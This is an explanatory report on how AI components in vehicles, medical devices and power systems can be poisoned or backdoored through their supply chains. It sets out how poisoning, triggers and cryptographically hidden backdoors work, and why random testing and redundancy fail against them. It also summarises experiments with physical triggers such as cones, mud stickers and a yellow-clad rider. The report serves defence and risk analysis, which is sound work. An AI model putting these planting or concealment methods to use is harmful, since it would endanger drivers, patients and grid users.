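# Compromised AI supply chains in vehicles, medical devices and energy systems: the safety risks and the rules meant to prevent them

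## How AI components reach vehicles, medical devices and power systems

Cars, medical devices and power equipment increasingly contain machine-learning models, and their manufacturers seldom make every part themselves. They buy or collect training data, download pretrained models, build on open-source libraries, install chips that run their own firmware, and send out updates after the sale. The AI supply chain consists of the data, models, software, hardware and services, including updates, that come from other parties.

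Governments and researchers divide the AI supply chain in slightly different ways. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, lists training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) separately lists the runtime, the software that executes a finished model on a particular machine. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) gives the fullest breakdown, with four layers. Three follow the life of a model: data acquisition, training, and "integration and inference", where developers build the trained model into a working system. The fourth is the shared infrastructure that the other three depend on, such as build servers, operating systems and graphics drivers. The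 supply chain forms a loop because logs from products in use feed into the next round of training.

For three typical products, the suppliers' contributions look roughly like this. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and pretrained weights are ones that somebody else has already learned.)

| Stage | Driver-assistance camera | Image-reading medical device | Battery and charging scheduler |
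|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Road footage, labels, uploads from cars | Hospital scans, radiologists' labels | Meter readings, weather records, charging histories |
| Pretrained weights | Large driving model | General image model | General forecasting model, if any |
| Libraries and runtimes | Training framework, in-car runtime | Training framework, hospital or cloud runtime | Forecasting library, server or controller runtime |
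| Build tools | Simulator, model converter, build server | Labelling platform, model converter, build server | Data pipeline, build server |
| Hardware modules | Cameras, radars, processing chip | Scanner, workstation | Meters, inverters, chargers, controllers |
| Remote updates | Maps, driving software | New model versions | Retrained model, device firmware |

### A camera in a car

Mobileye, founded in Israel, sells carmakers a processing chip and the software that interprets what the car's cameras see. In its annual report for 2025, the company reported that its chips were in more than 230 million vehicles and that it was working with more than 50 carmakers. Its products reach carmakers mainly through Tier 1 suppliers, which deliver parts and subsystems directly to them, according to *Mobileye Global Inc*, edgar.tools' summary of the company's filing. One of Mobileye's newer systems uses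 up to six cameras and up to five radars made by other firms, and carmakers can customise driving features on top of the core software.

Vehicles also send data back to suppliers. Mobileye estimates that over 8 million cars sent it road data in 2025, covering 34.5 billion miles. Its cloud software turns this data into detailed maps and sends them back to vehicles, so customers' own cars are also part of the supply chain.

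Some developers start from a model that another company has trained. NVIDIA offers the weights of a large driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and licenses them for commercial use. NVIDIA built it on another of its models, Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, Alpamayo models stay in the cloud, where they can label driving footage and act as "teachers" for the smaller "student" models that run in cars. A student learns to imitate its teacher's outputs, a process called distillation. NVIDIA reports more than 500,000 downloads for the model family, but that figure is a poor guide to how many cars on the road use a model derived from it.

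One supplier can cover several stages. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* gives the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an example of a pipeline in which NVIDIA provides the training computers, the simulation for validation and the in-car computing, with continuous software updates as one aim. The carmaker may therefore be checking a supplier's model with that same supplier's tools.

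Engineers usually have to shrink a model before it goes into a vehicle. One method, called quantisation, is to store each weight as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number. Smith and Ingram count this conversion as another point of attack, because the model that runs in the car is not exactly the one the developers trained.

### A program that reads X-rays

A hypothetical program that checks chest X-rays and moves suspected collapsed lungs to the top of the radiologist's list might be trained on images from several hospitals. Radiologists or a labelling firm mark each image, and the labels depend on who did the marking, what instructions they had and how the firm settled disagreements. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that data sources can change without notice. For example, a hospital might replace its archive system, and a field in the records might take on a new meaning. The next training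 set would then be different, even though nobody had issued a new version of anything.

The manufacturer might fine-tune a general image model by training it further on X-rays, using an open-source framework such as PyTorch. It would then convert the model into a format such as ONNX that the hospital's runtime can execute. A build server packages the model, code and libraries and signs the result. Whoever controls that server can insert malicious content into the package, and the signature will still be valid because the legitimate build system produced it.

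The hospital adds a computer and another manufacturer adds the X-ray machine. New versions of the model later arrive over the network. If someone has compressed the model, its numerical behaviour may change while its name stays the same. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that accuracy can then fall on cases near a decision boundary. Here those would be the faint, ambiguous images on which a radiologist might most want help.

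### A model that schedules batteries and chargers

In the power example, a company controls thousands of home batteries and vehicle chargers. Its model forecasts the next day's demand, solar output and prices, and a scheduling program turns the forecast into charging and discharging instructions for each device. Meters, chargers and inverters (which convert between a battery's direct current and the grid's alternating current) supply the readings, a weather service supplies its own forecasts, and a cloud company may host the software and data. If the company keeps retraining the model on new readings, each of those devices supplies training data for as long as it is connected.

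A forecasting model can endanger the power supply through the instructions based on its forecasts, but other models run on the equipment itself. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, describes industrial controllers that run small pretrained models to balance loads and detect anomalies. Equipment vendors also build in models that predict changes in grid frequency, and some devices may need an internet connection for their AI functions. An operator can therefore acquire a model by buying a controller. CISA urges operators to make vendors disclose what AI their products contain, where the models are hosted and how to turn the AI features off.

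### What counts as a compromise

A compromised component is a part that someone has deliberately altered, or built with a hidden function, before or during delivery. Other things can produce the same symptom. Suppose a car's camera system reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign:

- Somebody at a labelling firm planted false examples in the training data. This is a compromise.
- A tired annotator mislabelled a batch of signs. This is an honest error, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise treats poor data as a risk separate from deliberate poisoning.
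- A bug in an image-processing library let an intruder interfere with the picture. The bug is a vulnerability, an unintended weakness, and it was harmless until someone exploited it.
- The model is sound, and somebody has put a carefully designed sticker on the sign. Researchers call this evasion: the attacker manipulates the input and leaves the product alone.

The categories can overlap, since an attacker can use a vulnerability in a build server to create a compromised component. Some researchers prefer a single broad category, and *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) counts both adversarial and accidental problems as AI security issues. That makes sense for a developer who has to fix both, but it is less useful for judging safety rules, because a planted fault, unlike an accidental one, may be designed to evade the tests.

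### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

The stop sign is also the standard example of a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour or access that stays inactive until a chosen condition or command triggers it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the first such attack on an image classifier to the BadNets work of Gu and colleagues in 2017. They added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice, so the model learned to associate the patch with that class. In the version that Smith and Ingram reproduce, the patch is a yellow square, and the model classifies a stop sign carrying it as a speed limit sign.

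Changing the training examples is called data poisoning, and the yellow square is the trigger. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test cases in which the model does what the attacker intended. If the model classifies 190 of 200 stop signs with yellow squares as speed limit signs, the rate is 95%. The same model might classify clean signs as accurately as an unpoisoned model, in which case a test on clean signs would show nothing wrong.

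Cruder poisoning makes the model worse at everything, and NIST considers it usually detectable because ordinary accuracy scores drop. An attacker with access to the finished model can also plant a backdoor by altering its weights directly, without needing the training data. Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that compromising a single hardware component could let attackers change model weights. A backdoor in ordinary software or firmware, such as a hidden remote login in a vehicle charger, may have nothing to do with machine learning.

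NIST describes poisoning as hard to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training, and the few documented cases involve online services that kept learning from new submissions. A supply chain can give an attacker access to a system, and Smith and Ingram add that, with access, ordinary intrusion into the AI part of a system is often easier than the mathematically refined attacks common in the academic literature.

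### Unaltered, traceable and still wrong

Suppliers commonly offer assurances about a component's integrity and provenance. Integrity means that the component has not changed since its supplier released it. Provenance is the record of who made it, from what, and how it reached the product. It is easy to read too much into these assurances, since neither shows that the component behaves correctly.

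Integrity checks usually rely on a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that such a check verifies data only against its source and misses anything that happened before publication. If an honest supplier trains a model on a dataset that someone has poisoned to create a backdoor, the finished model will contain the backdoor but still match its hash, and its provenance record may be accurate.

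### What AI adds to an ordinary software supply chain

Much of this is familiar from other software. In its guidance on component inventories for AI, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) notes that AI systems are also software systems, so ordinary software inventories still apply. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise finds that most hardware risks are similar to conventional ones. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI differs in three ways.

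Engineers can follow a program's logic by reading its code, but they cannot read a model's weights this way. A model's behaviour is spread over millions or billions of numbers, and inspecting them does not reveal how it will respond to a trigger such as a yellow square in an image. Some techniques look for signs of a backdoor, but none is comparable to reading source code.

A model can also derive from several earlier models and datasets. A distilled student model inherits from its teacher and from the data used in distillation, and developers can merge several models by averaging their weights. A student of Alpamayo 2 Super would derive from that model, from the Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner model behind it, and from the datasets behind both. A flaw may not survive every step, but anyone tracing a fault has to check every source, and the records are incomplete. When investigators found child abuse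 images in a dataset of five billion items in 2023, no software could list the models trained on it.

The third difference is that training is hard to repeat exactly. With conventional software, an independent party can often detect tampering by compiling the same source code again and comparing the two files bit for bit. This method does not work for training, because two runs can end with different weights even if nobody has tampered with either. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order. These tiny differences grow over millions of training steps.

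The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends reproducible builds for models, in which users assemble the final model from its components and check the result. Cesarano and Monperrus seem right to doubt that this works for large training runs. With small models, which include many medical and forecasting models, a developer can often get identical weights twice by fixing the random seed, the software versions and the hardware. Even for large models, the steps before and after training, such as data preparation and file conversion, can be repeated exactly. Cesarano and Monperrus propose checking those steps with hashes, so that users have to take only the training step on trust.

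They also measured how much ordinary software AI systems depend on. They chose 48 open-source projects with documented production use, at least one for each role in an AI system. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies and pull in 11,508 packages when indirect dependencies are included. Together, the projects and packages contain about 392 million lines of code, with nearly four lines in the packages for every line in the projects. The sample covers AI systems in general and includes many language-model tools, so a camera chip will contain far less. Still, shared general-purpose infrastructure accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines in the projects themselves, which suggests that an attacker may be able to reach an AI product without touching anything specific to AI.

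### From an altered part to an injury

Security, in CISA's usage, is about protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. Safety is about physical harm to people or property. Engineers call the relevant discipline functional safety: keeping risk acceptably low when electrical, electronic or software parts malfunction. A stolen dataset is a security failure that may injure nobody, and a worn sensor can cause a crash without any attacker. A compromised component matters for safety only if four things all happen:

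1. The altered part enters the product.
2. It survives validation, the testing and review before release.
3. Something activates it, such as a trigger, a date or a remote command.
4. The resulting output gets past the remaining safeguards and affects the physical world.

The probability of harm is the probability of entry, times the probability of survival given entry, and so on for each later step on the list. An attack success rate measures only the chance that a model misbehaves once the backdoor is in place and the trigger is in view. It doesn't cover how the backdoor got there or what happens after the model misbehaves.

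An attacker chooses the design of the attack, so the four numbers should not be estimated like failure rates for worn parts. A very rare trigger helps an altered component pass validation, but someone then has to put the trigger in front of the camera. A remote command avoids that problem but needs a working connection. A single compromise can also affect many systems, since a supplier may ship the same altered file to every vehicle, hospital or charger it serves.

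The sectors differ most in whether a person or another system can catch an AI component's error before it causes harm. With basic driver assistance, the driver remains responsible and can brake, but a robotaxi has no driver. A radiologist may still read an X-ray that the program marked as normal, but perhaps hours later than the patient needed. For industrial and power systems, CISA recommends failsafes that return control to conventional automation or manual operation, and limits on how far AI may control equipment without a human involved. Mobileye describes an automated driving design that fails only if two subsystems fail at the same time. How well this protects against a planted fault depends on whether the same altered part can reach both subsystems.

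## What analysis shows about testing and redundancy against a planted fault

Engineers normally guard against faulty parts by testing the product until they are confident that dangerous failures are rare, and by duplicating important parts so that one failure isn't enough to cause harm. Both methods suit parts that wear out, because such parts fail at a fairly steady rate in tests and in use, and two seldom fail at the same moment. But an attacker can design a planted fault to stay inactive during tests, and both copies of a part may contain it.

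### Random testing and rare triggers

Suppose that a driver-assistance camera contains a backdoor whose trigger appears in one of every million ordinary road scenes. The manufacturer tests the camera on 100,000 scenes chosen at random. Each scene lacks the trigger with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶, so the chance that at least one scene contains it is:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%

About nine times out of ten, the test set does not contain the trigger. It would need about three million scenes to have a 95% chance of containing it.

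Even if the trigger appears during testing, the testers may not notice. A camera that misreads 1% of all scenes makes about 1,000 errors in a test of this size, and the trigger adds only one. To find the planted fault, someone would have to work out why that particular scene was misread.

The average failure rate is also misleading because an attacker can choose where and when the errors happen. One extra error per million scenes might be tolerable if a worn sensor caused it, since the errors would be scattered over many roads and days. But if an attacker sticks the yellow square on a stop sign at a busy junction on a foggy night, almost every affected car that approaches will misread the sign, and the average over all scenes will hardly change. The relevant measure is the probability of failure when the trigger is present, and random testing provides almost no information about it.

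*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about a bank that buys a loan-approval model. The bank can easily check the model's overall accuracy on a random sample of customers, but this will not reveal wrong answers on rare inputs.

### Two channels with the same flaw

Now suppose the car has two channels, each able to detect an obstacle and apply the brakes. Each misses one obstacle in a thousand, and the car hits the obstacle only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, the probability of a collision is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

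Real channels usually have something in common, such as a power supply, a software library or the fog in front of both sensors. When several supposedly independent safeguards fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A simple way to allow for this is to estimate what share of each channel's failures will affect both channels at once. If the share is 10%, the probability that both miss is:

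(0.1 × 10⁻³) + (0.9 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 10⁻⁴

Nearly all of this comes from the first term, which represents the shared failures. The second channel has therefore made the car only ten times safer rather than a thousand times safer.

Engineers estimate that share from experience with accidental faults, so it does not account for a backdoor in a model that both channels run. If both cameras have the trigger in view and the attack success rate is 95%, the probability that both channels fail could be about 95%.

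| Situation | Chance that both channels miss the obstacle |
|---|---|
| Independent channels | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% of failures have a common cause | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Same backdoored model in both, trigger in view | Can approach 1 |
| One backdoored model, one clean and independent channel, trigger in view | About 10⁻³ |

### One vendor's model in many hospitals

The same problem arises when many sites depend on one supplier. Suppose 200 hospitals each use an X-ray model that has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous flaw. If the models are unrelated, an average of two hospitals will have a flawed one, and there is practically no chance that all 200 will. If all the hospitals use one vendor's model, the average is still two, but there is a 99% chance that no hospital is affected and a 1% chance that every hospital is.

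*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a hostile state, a competitor or a rogue employee slips 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned examples into the data on which a vendor pretrains a medical model. Hospitals license the model and fine-tune it on their own records, but the backdoor survives. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that the backdoor would reach 50 to 200 institutions and take more than a year to detect, partly because no single hospital would see the whole pattern.

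This is one of eight hypothetical scenarios that the authors built from 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025. In another, an attacker pays several hundred people to visit clinics and report scripted symptoms, so that false cases enter the records that a health system later uses to train its models.

The authors acknowledge that none of this has happened and that the detection times and effects on patients are expert judgements. They do not derive the figure of 50 to 200 institutions from data. They base the vendor scenario on a preprint about backdoors that persist as a model keeps learning, and on the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders tampered with a software company's build process and reached thousands of its customers. SolarWinds is good evidence that one vendor can spread a compromised component widely, but it is not evidence about whether a backdoor in a medical model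 would survive fine-tuning at each hospital.

The study also grades its confidence in each of its eight scenarios. A "high" grade requires direct support from research relevant to health care, and no scenario receives it. Five, including the vendor scenario, are graded "medium", and three are graded "low".

The study's measurements come from other researchers' experiments, in which 100 to 500 poisoned examples were typically enough to plant a backdoor, with attack success rates of 60% to 95%. Most of these experiments used standard collections of everyday images or general text. The main reference for radiology and pathology models is BadNets, which is best known for its stop sign experiment. The experiments support the claim that a few hundred examples can be enough, and that a large dataset may not dilute their effect. They don't measure how often an attacker could get those examples into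 a vendor's training data, or how often a doctor would catch the resulting error. The range of 50 to 200 is best treated as a stand-in for the vendor's number of customers, which a regulator could ask for.

### When a second safeguard helps

A second safeguard restores protection if the attacker's change cannot reach it. For example, one of the car's two channels could run a clean model from a different supplier. When the trigger is in view, the backdoored channel fails and the car depends on the clean one, which misses one obstacle in a thousand. This is far better than near-certain failure, but a thousand times worse than the 10⁻⁶ that two independent channels seemed to offer.

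Buying from two companies does not guarantee this independence. Both may have fine-tuned the same pretrained model, trained on the same public dataset or distilled their models from the same teacher model, so the carmaker needs to know where each model came from.

The effect of a backdoor also depends on how the product combines the two channels. If either channel can apply the brakes, one backdoored channel cannot prevent braking, but it can cause an emergency stop on a motorway. If both must agree, it cannot cause a false stop, but it can prevent a necessary one. A majority vote among three channels prevents both failures as long as the attacker controls only one channel.

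For hospitals, Abtahi and colleagues propose running models from several vendors on the same cases and watching for unusual patterns of disagreement. Their method, MEDLEY, can also compare a model with its own earlier versions. Nobody has yet tested it in a clinical trial, and the authors have not assessed what it would cost to run. They note that expert radiologists disagree on roughly 3% to 5% of cases. If models disagreed as often, 100,000 scans would produce 3,000 to 5,000 ordinary disagreements. A backdoor that affected a whole group of patients might stand out against these, but one aimed at three particular patients almost certainly would not.

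Physical limits can work even if no one notices the attack. A battery's protection circuit can disconnect the battery at a fixed voltage, regardless of the scheduling model's output. Abtahi and colleagues give a medical example, Dynasmile, an orthodontics program that reduces a video of a smile to eight measurements and 13 landmarks on the face and teeth. If a poisoned model places a landmark in an anatomically impossible position, a simple check will catch it.

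Limits of this kind catch only outputs outside the permitted range. "No collapsed lung" is always a possible reading of an X-ray, and 50 km/h is an ordinary speed limit. Thousands of chargers could also switch on together while each stayed within its own limits. And if the supplier's updates can change the limits, so can anyone who compromises those updates.

The other option is a simple independent monitor. An emergency brake could use only radar measurements of distance and closing speed, with a program short enough for an engineer to read in full. A yellow square on a sign would not affect it. The brake would not recognise a stop sign either, so it might prevent a collision with a crossing lorry but would not stop the car from entering the junction. A monitor that takes its list of nearby objects from the compromised camera would add almost no protection.

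### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if certain standard assumptions in cryptography are true, in some cases a manufacturer cannot avoid the expense of extra safeguards by examining the model, however closely.

In their setting, a client pays another company to train a classifier. An honest company runs an agreed training procedure and delivers a model, h. A dishonest one delivers a different model, h̃, and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can slightly alter any input x to get an input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained model. An efficient algorithm is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

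The black-box version of the theorem covers a tester who can submit inputs and read the outputs but cannot look inside the model. It applies to any classifier and assumes a secure digital signature scheme, which lets the holder of a secret key produce codes that others can verify but cannot forge. The dishonest company adds a hidden check that changes the model's answer if small details of the input form a valid signature. A tester would in effect have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. If a random scene had a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of passing the check, which is a typical security level, the test of 100,000 scenes would have about a 3 × 10⁻³⁴ chance of finding the backdoor. Seeing some triggered inputs would not help anyone without the key to make new ones.

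In the white-box version, the tester has everything, including the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. The authors proved this stronger result for two simple kinds of model:

- **Random Fourier features.** This method passes the input through many randomly chosen waves and learns how to weight the results. The proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. It is hard if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case.
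- **Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units**, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard, meaning the search for a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. That assumption rests in turn on the difficulty of the planted clique problem: finding a group of points, all connected to one another, that someone has hidden in a random network.

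A modern camera model has many layers, so the white-box proofs do not cover it. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) notes that the 2022 work left the general white-box question open, and extends the idea to models that a developer has obfuscated (deliberately made hard to read). The black-box version does cover the camera model, but a buyer who can open the model file might find the signature check.

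A signature works only if every digit is right. An attacker could edit the last digits of a meter reading or of the pixel values in a scan file, but a camera photographing a sticker through rain is unlikely to record the exact pixel values needed. The black-box result therefore seems more relevant to the medical and power examples than to a sticker on a road sign.

How well an attacker can hide a backdoor also depends on their position in the supply chain. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that someone who can only poison the training labels cannot hide a backdoor this well. The model has to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender with full access to the model and equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. The attacker cannot avoid this by choosing a rule too hard for the defender to learn,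 because the model could not learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rule rose together when the rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. A dishonest labelling firm thus has fewer ways to hide a backdoor than a dishonest model vendor, who can also tamper with the random numbers or edit the weights. But the defender still needs examples of the trigger, which Kaneko's proof assumes are available. With a one-in-a-million trigger, finding examples may be the hardest part.

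### Whether the cryptographic results of 2026 matter

Several cryptographic schemes and assumptions were broken or attacked in 2026, but no known result breaks those the theorem relies on.

In November, Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on "structured" lattices, whose extra algebraic regularities make encryption faster. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack is far from practical. Anthropic found no better attacks on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on them. Continuous Learning With Errors rests on unstructured lattices, so the proof for random Fourier features is unaffected.

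An earlier claim could have been more serious. In August, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) described a fast method for a problem closely tied to lattices in general. *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* (Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry, 2026) then proved that the algorithm cannot work.

In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve (*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, 2026). The backdoor theorem needs a different assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for its own underlying problems. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still much slower than polynomial. For planted clique, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reported in September that nobody knew a polynomial-time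 method once the hidden group is much smaller than √n, where n is the number of points in the network. The October refutation does not by itself provide one.

For the black-box version, an attacker needs only one secure signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens one such scheme, HAWK. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They gave few details but said that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Those standards include signature schemes, so an attacker could still use one of them.

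### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2022 paper also considers what a client could do about a backdoor that nobody can detect. The client could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the company used them properly. This would block the white-box attacks, but the proof takes much more computing than the training. The method also helps only if the client already knows which training procedure to specify, and many clients hire a company because they don't. Training the delivered model a little further may not help, since the signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger, but only if the client knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are.

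Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), including two of the same authors, offer a more hopeful answer in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They compare their defence to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. They start from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at some maximum as a clock does, and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, then has it add the two results. The u cancels out, and the program never receives the original question. At least one of the three steps will go wrong in fewer than half of the attempts, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

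The same idea applies to models that are accurate on average but may contain a backdoor. The methods query the model at random points drawn from the ordinary data, where a rare backdoor is unlikely to be active, and combine the answers. Adding noise to the input is a weaker defence because all the queries stay close to the original input, and an attacker can corrupt that whole region.

But to combine the answers, the defender must know something about the mathematical form of the correct ones. The proofs cover cases where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. A forecast of electricity demand might qualify if demand depends almost linearly on temperature. Nobody knows a comparably simple formula for whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, so a hospital still needs a radiologist or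 another independent check. The authors also show that no method of this kind can work for every possible type of data, and they call their results preliminary evidence for real-world models.

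## Experiments on driving models

The BadNets experiment of 2017 used a model that only classified pictures, and it misclassified a stop sign that had a yellow square on it. Such an error becomes dangerous when it changes what the car does, so later experiments have tested models that find lanes, forecast traffic or choose the car's path.

### A rider who vanishes from the forecast

In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a world model, which in driving is a model that predicts the next frames of a video from the previous few. Some experimental systems pass this forecast to a planner, a second model that picks the points the car should drive through. The researchers used an open-source pair, VaViM for forecasting and VaVAM for planning, and fine-tuned VaViM on front-camera clips from nuScenes, a public driving dataset.

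Each clip has eight frames: four that the model receives as input and four that it learns to predict. In the poisoned clips, an oncoming delivery rider in yellow was edited into the first four frames. The last four were left unaltered, so they show an ordinary stretch of road without the rider. The model learned from these clips to predict that a rider in yellow is about to disappear.

The authors then trained the planner only on correct driving data. It still inherited the fault because it relies on the world model's forecast, which showed a clear road.

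The training set had 28,130 clips. In the main experiment, poisoned clips made up 5% of those the model saw in each pass through the data. With the rider visible in all four observed frames, the results were:

| | No poisoning | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider missing from all four predicted frames | 18.8% | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Planner chose to go when it should have slowed or stopped | 17.5% | 83.8% | 90.3% |
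| Both | 12.5% | 70.0% | 86.2% |

The unpoisoned model already lost the rider in almost one case in five, so the poisoning accounts for about 74 of the 92.5 percentage points. On clips without the rider, the poisoned models predicted slightly more realistic frames and planned slightly more accurate paths than the unpoisoned one, so an ordinary performance check would not have revealed the poisoning.

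A more varied test might have exposed the problem, because the poisoned model tends to fail on other riders too. When the authors dressed the rider in blue, the 5% model still produced the full failure in 24.6% of cases, and a yellow bicycle produced it in 31.4%. Someone testing the model on streets full of cyclists could notice this. The trigger is also much more common than the one-in-a-million scene in the earlier calculation. In a city where a delivery company dresses its riders in yellow, an attacker would not have to place anything on the road, but testers would also keep encountering the trigger.

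The attacker in this study needs only to slip clips into the fine-tuning data, with no access to the planner or the car. The evidence is narrow, though, because the study tested only one open-source pipeline, one trigger and one camera. The percentages may also be rough, since the number of triggered test cases is unclear and an appendix lists only 28 triggered validation clips for the 5% setting.

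The test was also open-loop, so the authors scored the planned path against recorded footage and no car, real or simulated, moved in response. The planner never received a later frame, with the rider closer, in which it might have changed the path. The set-up had no emergency braking, second sensor or driver.

### Other cars as the trigger

In a closed-loop test, the model's decisions move the car and so change what the model sees next. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in the MetaDrive driving simulator for *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*. The movements of other cars trigger the backdoor. For example, when two cars pass the victim car at the same time, it suddenly turns left or brakes.

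Chen and colleagues attacked five driving agents trained by offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed log of past driving where each action has a score. The attacker can edit the whole log, as a dishonest annotation company might, but does not know which training algorithm the developer will use. The researchers poisoned 10% of the data by changing both the recorded actions and their scores.

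The best-performing agent was poisoned to turn suddenly left when two cars passed together. This trigger caused every trip to fail on easy, medium and hard maps. Without it, the same agent failed on 0%, 15% and 33% of trips, respectively. A more complicated trigger, in which one car brakes in front while another overtakes, was harder to plant and caused failure on 90%, 73% and 56% of trips. Each figure is an average over 100 trips.

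The agents differed a good deal. One that simply copies the logged actions failed on 31% of hard trips with the trigger and 35% without it, but the trigger increased its average deviation from an unpoisoned agent's path about twelvefold.

At first, patterns that merely resembled the trigger, such as a single passing car, also activated the backdoor, and the agent failed on 78% to 100% of those trips. Chen and colleagues then added near-miss examples in which the car drives correctly, which cut the failure rate to between 9% and 13% on the medium and hard maps. Without this step, ordinary traffic would soon expose the backdoor.

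A second sensor would do little to stop this attack, because the fault is in the agent's decision: the other cars are actually there, and every sensor would detect them correctly. An independent check on the planned manoeuvre could still stop the car from steering off the road, but the agent's commands went straight to the steering and throttle, with no such check and no driver. The simulator also gave the agent clean information about its surroundings instead of raw sensor data, which probably made the trigger easier to recognise than it would be on a real road.

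### Lane detection on physical vehicles

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) came closest to demonstrating a crash in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their trigger was a pair of traffic cones near a lane line, one standing and one lying down. They tested it on two vehicles, a development car built for Baidu's Apollo driving software and a Weston unmanned ground vehicle. In one test, the ground vehicle identified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees.

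The paper's main text gives no speeds, distances to the cones or success rate over repeated runs. It also mentions no emergency braking, second sensor or safety driver. The crash therefore shows that the failure can happen, but it can't be used to calculate the risk.

Han and colleagues used a public set of road images, poisoned between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images, and tested four types of lane detector. With the cones in view, the poisoned models predicted an average direction of travel that was wrong by 18 to 26 degrees, depending on the detector, compared with 1 to 3 degrees for unpoisoned models. Even 20 poisoned images, or about 0.6% of the training set, produced errors of 16 to 25 degrees.

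The attacker here is a data vendor or labelling firm. In the cruder version of the attack, the labels are visibly wrong, and a careful reviewer could catch them. In the subtler version, each image has the right label but turns into a different picture when the training software shrinks it to the model's input size. Someone checking the full-size images would miss the change.

Triggers work less reliably on real roads than on datasets. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) tested the cone trigger on edited images under changing conditions. On one detector, the trigger's score fell from 94% to 55% when the cones were in a different position, and to 51% in bright sunlight.

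The attack probably weakened more than the fall in its score suggests. The score is the share of lane points that land where the attacker wants them, and it seems to have a floor of about 50%. A plain white patch that had little effect on another detector still scored about 53% in every condition, so a score of 51% may mean that the attack had stopped working. The same paper proposes a sturdier trigger, irregular spots of mud, which scored above 86% on the first detector in all the conditions tested.

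The authors also prepared a physical trial with a JetBot, a small robot car, on an indoor track. It drove at 1 km/h past A4-sized mud-pattern stickers, steering by the lane detector alone. At that speed, a vehicle heading 20 degrees off course drifts sideways by about 10 cm a second, compared with nearly 5 metres a second at 50 km/h. A trial this slow can show that the trigger works through a real camera, but not whether a driver on a real road would have time to correct the steering. Lane-keeping systems usually limit how sharply they steer, which would give the driver more time than these figures suggest.

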